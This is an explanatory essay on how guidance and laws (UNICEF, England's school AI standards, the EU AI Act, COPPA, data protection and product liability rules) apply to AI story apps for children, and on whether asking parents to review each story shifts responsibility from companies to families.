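UNICEF published the third edition of its guidance on AI and children in December 2025. In it, UNICEF asks governments and companies to keep children safe, protect their privacy, treat them fairly and be accountable for AI systems. The guidance can apply to a bedtime-story app as well as a classroom tool, but it isn't law, so UNICEF won't fine a company that ignores it, though the company may get bad publicity.

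England's Department for Education updated its standards for generative AI products in schools in January 2026. Under the standards, suppliers should filter harmful content, monitor how pupils use the product, protect pupils' data and test the product properly. The supplier that deals with the school is responsible for assuring that this is done, even if another company made the underlying model. A parent who downloads a story app at home doesn't get the same assurance, unless the company chooses to meet the standards everywhere.

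The EU AI Act comes closest to a rule about review. Article 14, on human oversight, mentions automation bias and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. However, this applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems used to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned or detect cheating in exams, but not systems used to write bedtime stories. A European school version of AdaptED Stories might come closer to being high-risk, because it uses records of children's comprehension to recommend what to do next.

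Other parts of the Act do apply to home apps. One bans AI that exploits age-related vulnerability in a way likely to cause significant harm. Another requires providers to mark AI-generated text and images so that software can detect them. The mark doesn't have to be visible, so parents won't necessarily get the cover label they asked for.

In the US, the main federal rule on children's privacy, under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), requires online services aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child, including photos and voice recordings. A revised version requires separate consent before a company passes a child's data to third parties, unless that is integral to the service. Companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of the revised version.

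COPPA covers information collected from children, not information about them that adults provide, so it doesn't apply when a grandmother uploads her grandson's photo to a service for adults. It applies much more clearly to a storytelling app that records a 5-year-old's voice. Even then, a parent who consents to the data collection hasn't approved any page of the story.

European and UK data protection law is broader because it protects the child's photo no matter who uploads it. The grandmother is generally exempt when she acts purely for her family, but the company that processes the photo is not.

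| Rules | Binding? | Do they reach a home story app? |
|---|---|---|
| UNICEF guidance | No | Yes, as advice |
| England's standards for schools | They set what schools should expect of suppliers | No |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Yes, for high-risk systems | Generally no |
| EU AI Act, marking of AI content | Yes | Yes |
| COPPA | Yes | If it collects data from children under 13 |
| European and UK data protection law | Yes | Yes, including photos from relatives |

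The EU's new product liability directive, a separate law, covers who pays when a product injures someone. It includes software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A company's liability isn't reduced because a third party also made a mistake, which might help a child whose parent had approved a bad page. But the directive doesn't treat the content of digital files, such as e-books, as a product. If a child copied a dangerous picture, the company could argue that the picture was content and the app had worked properly, and no court has yet had to decide whether that argument is valid.

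### Does review shift the responsibility to families?

A company that asks parents to approve every story gets free labour and possibly someone to blame. If a child later burns a hand while imitating a picture, the company can produce a record showing that the mother pressed "confirm". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", meaning someone who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system.

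People have made similar complaints about social media. When Meta called in 2023 for app stores to get parents' approval before teenagers download apps, critics wanted the company to do more than "pass the buck to parents and app stores", according to Improve the News' *Meta calls for app stores to enforce parental approvals*. That dispute was about older children and a different product, but StoryKit's adults-only policy also makes the parent the user, although the story is for the child.

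Developers can sometimes review stories in far less time than parents would need. Families used Let's Story for 2.4 million sessions in six months. If each session had involved a new story and a parent had spent three minutes checking it, the total would have been 120,000 hours. The app's lists allow 3 × 10 × 10 × 3 = 900 combinations of plot, setting, character and theme, if the child picks one of each. The developers could store one story for each combination, and one person could read all 900 in 45 hours at the same pace. Ten people could each read every story in a total of 450 hours, and parents could still check for anything that might upset their own child.

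This doesn't work for a story about one child's fear of the dentist, and the reply to the argument is stronger there. Parents have long decided which books suit their children. A company doesn't know that a particular boy gags when something touches his tongue, and finding out would require collecting a lot of private information. If companies alone were responsible for every upset, they might also filter as strictly as the PG-Story classifier did and remove monsters that many parents want in the stories.

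Parents in the NC State study also wanted a say. They wanted both a cover label, so that they could make an informed choice, and experts to screen the pictures.

The argument is therefore right about only some faults. It makes sense to give the main responsibility for each fault to whoever can prevent it most easily.

| Fault | Who should have the main responsibility | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or a dangerous act in a picture | Company | It can test thousands of pictures before release |
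| Hardly any female characters | Company | It can count across all its stories |
| A false statement about food or animals | Company | One expert correction can help every family |
| A scene that frightens this particular child | Parent | The parent knows the child |
| A harmful goal in a therapeutic story | Whoever sets the goal, with professional advice | Checking the wording won't reveal it |
| A photo used without permission | The uploader and the company | Both can act before processing it |

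Parents would still catch some of the faults in the first three rows, and should tell the company when they do. But the company shouldn't rely on parents to find faults. Before release, it could generate a large sample of stories, pay people to check them and publish how many faults they found. If 5% of the stories contained a dangerous picture, giving parents an approval button would not justify selling the app.

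Companies can also do some of the reviewing. Imagitime told WIRED that its books are "not simply AI-generated" and that writers and illustrators partly edit them. If these editors read every finished book, they would provide something close to the expert screening that parents wanted. Editing only a few templates would be cheaper, but would leave families to review the personalised pages. Xu notes that publishers, librarians and reviewers, who traditionally vet children's books, are nearly absent from the self-publishing platforms where many AI-generated books now appear.

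Parents who find reviewing too much work could also turn to less careful tools. *Open Problem* (Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen, 2026) argues that general chatbots outcompete AI tools designed for children, partly because the children's tools arrive later and need an adult's permission. It cites a survey in which more than half of the children who had been given such a tool still mostly used other platforms. Only 4% named an educational or school tool as the one they used most.

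Hallitschke and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis, and the surveys they rely on mainly cover children aged 8 and over. A parent usually picks the app for a 4-year-old. But parents are in a hurry too, and a general chatbot will write a dragon story without requiring anyone's approval. If the parent then reads it aloud straight from the screen, the company's own safeguards are the only check the story has had.
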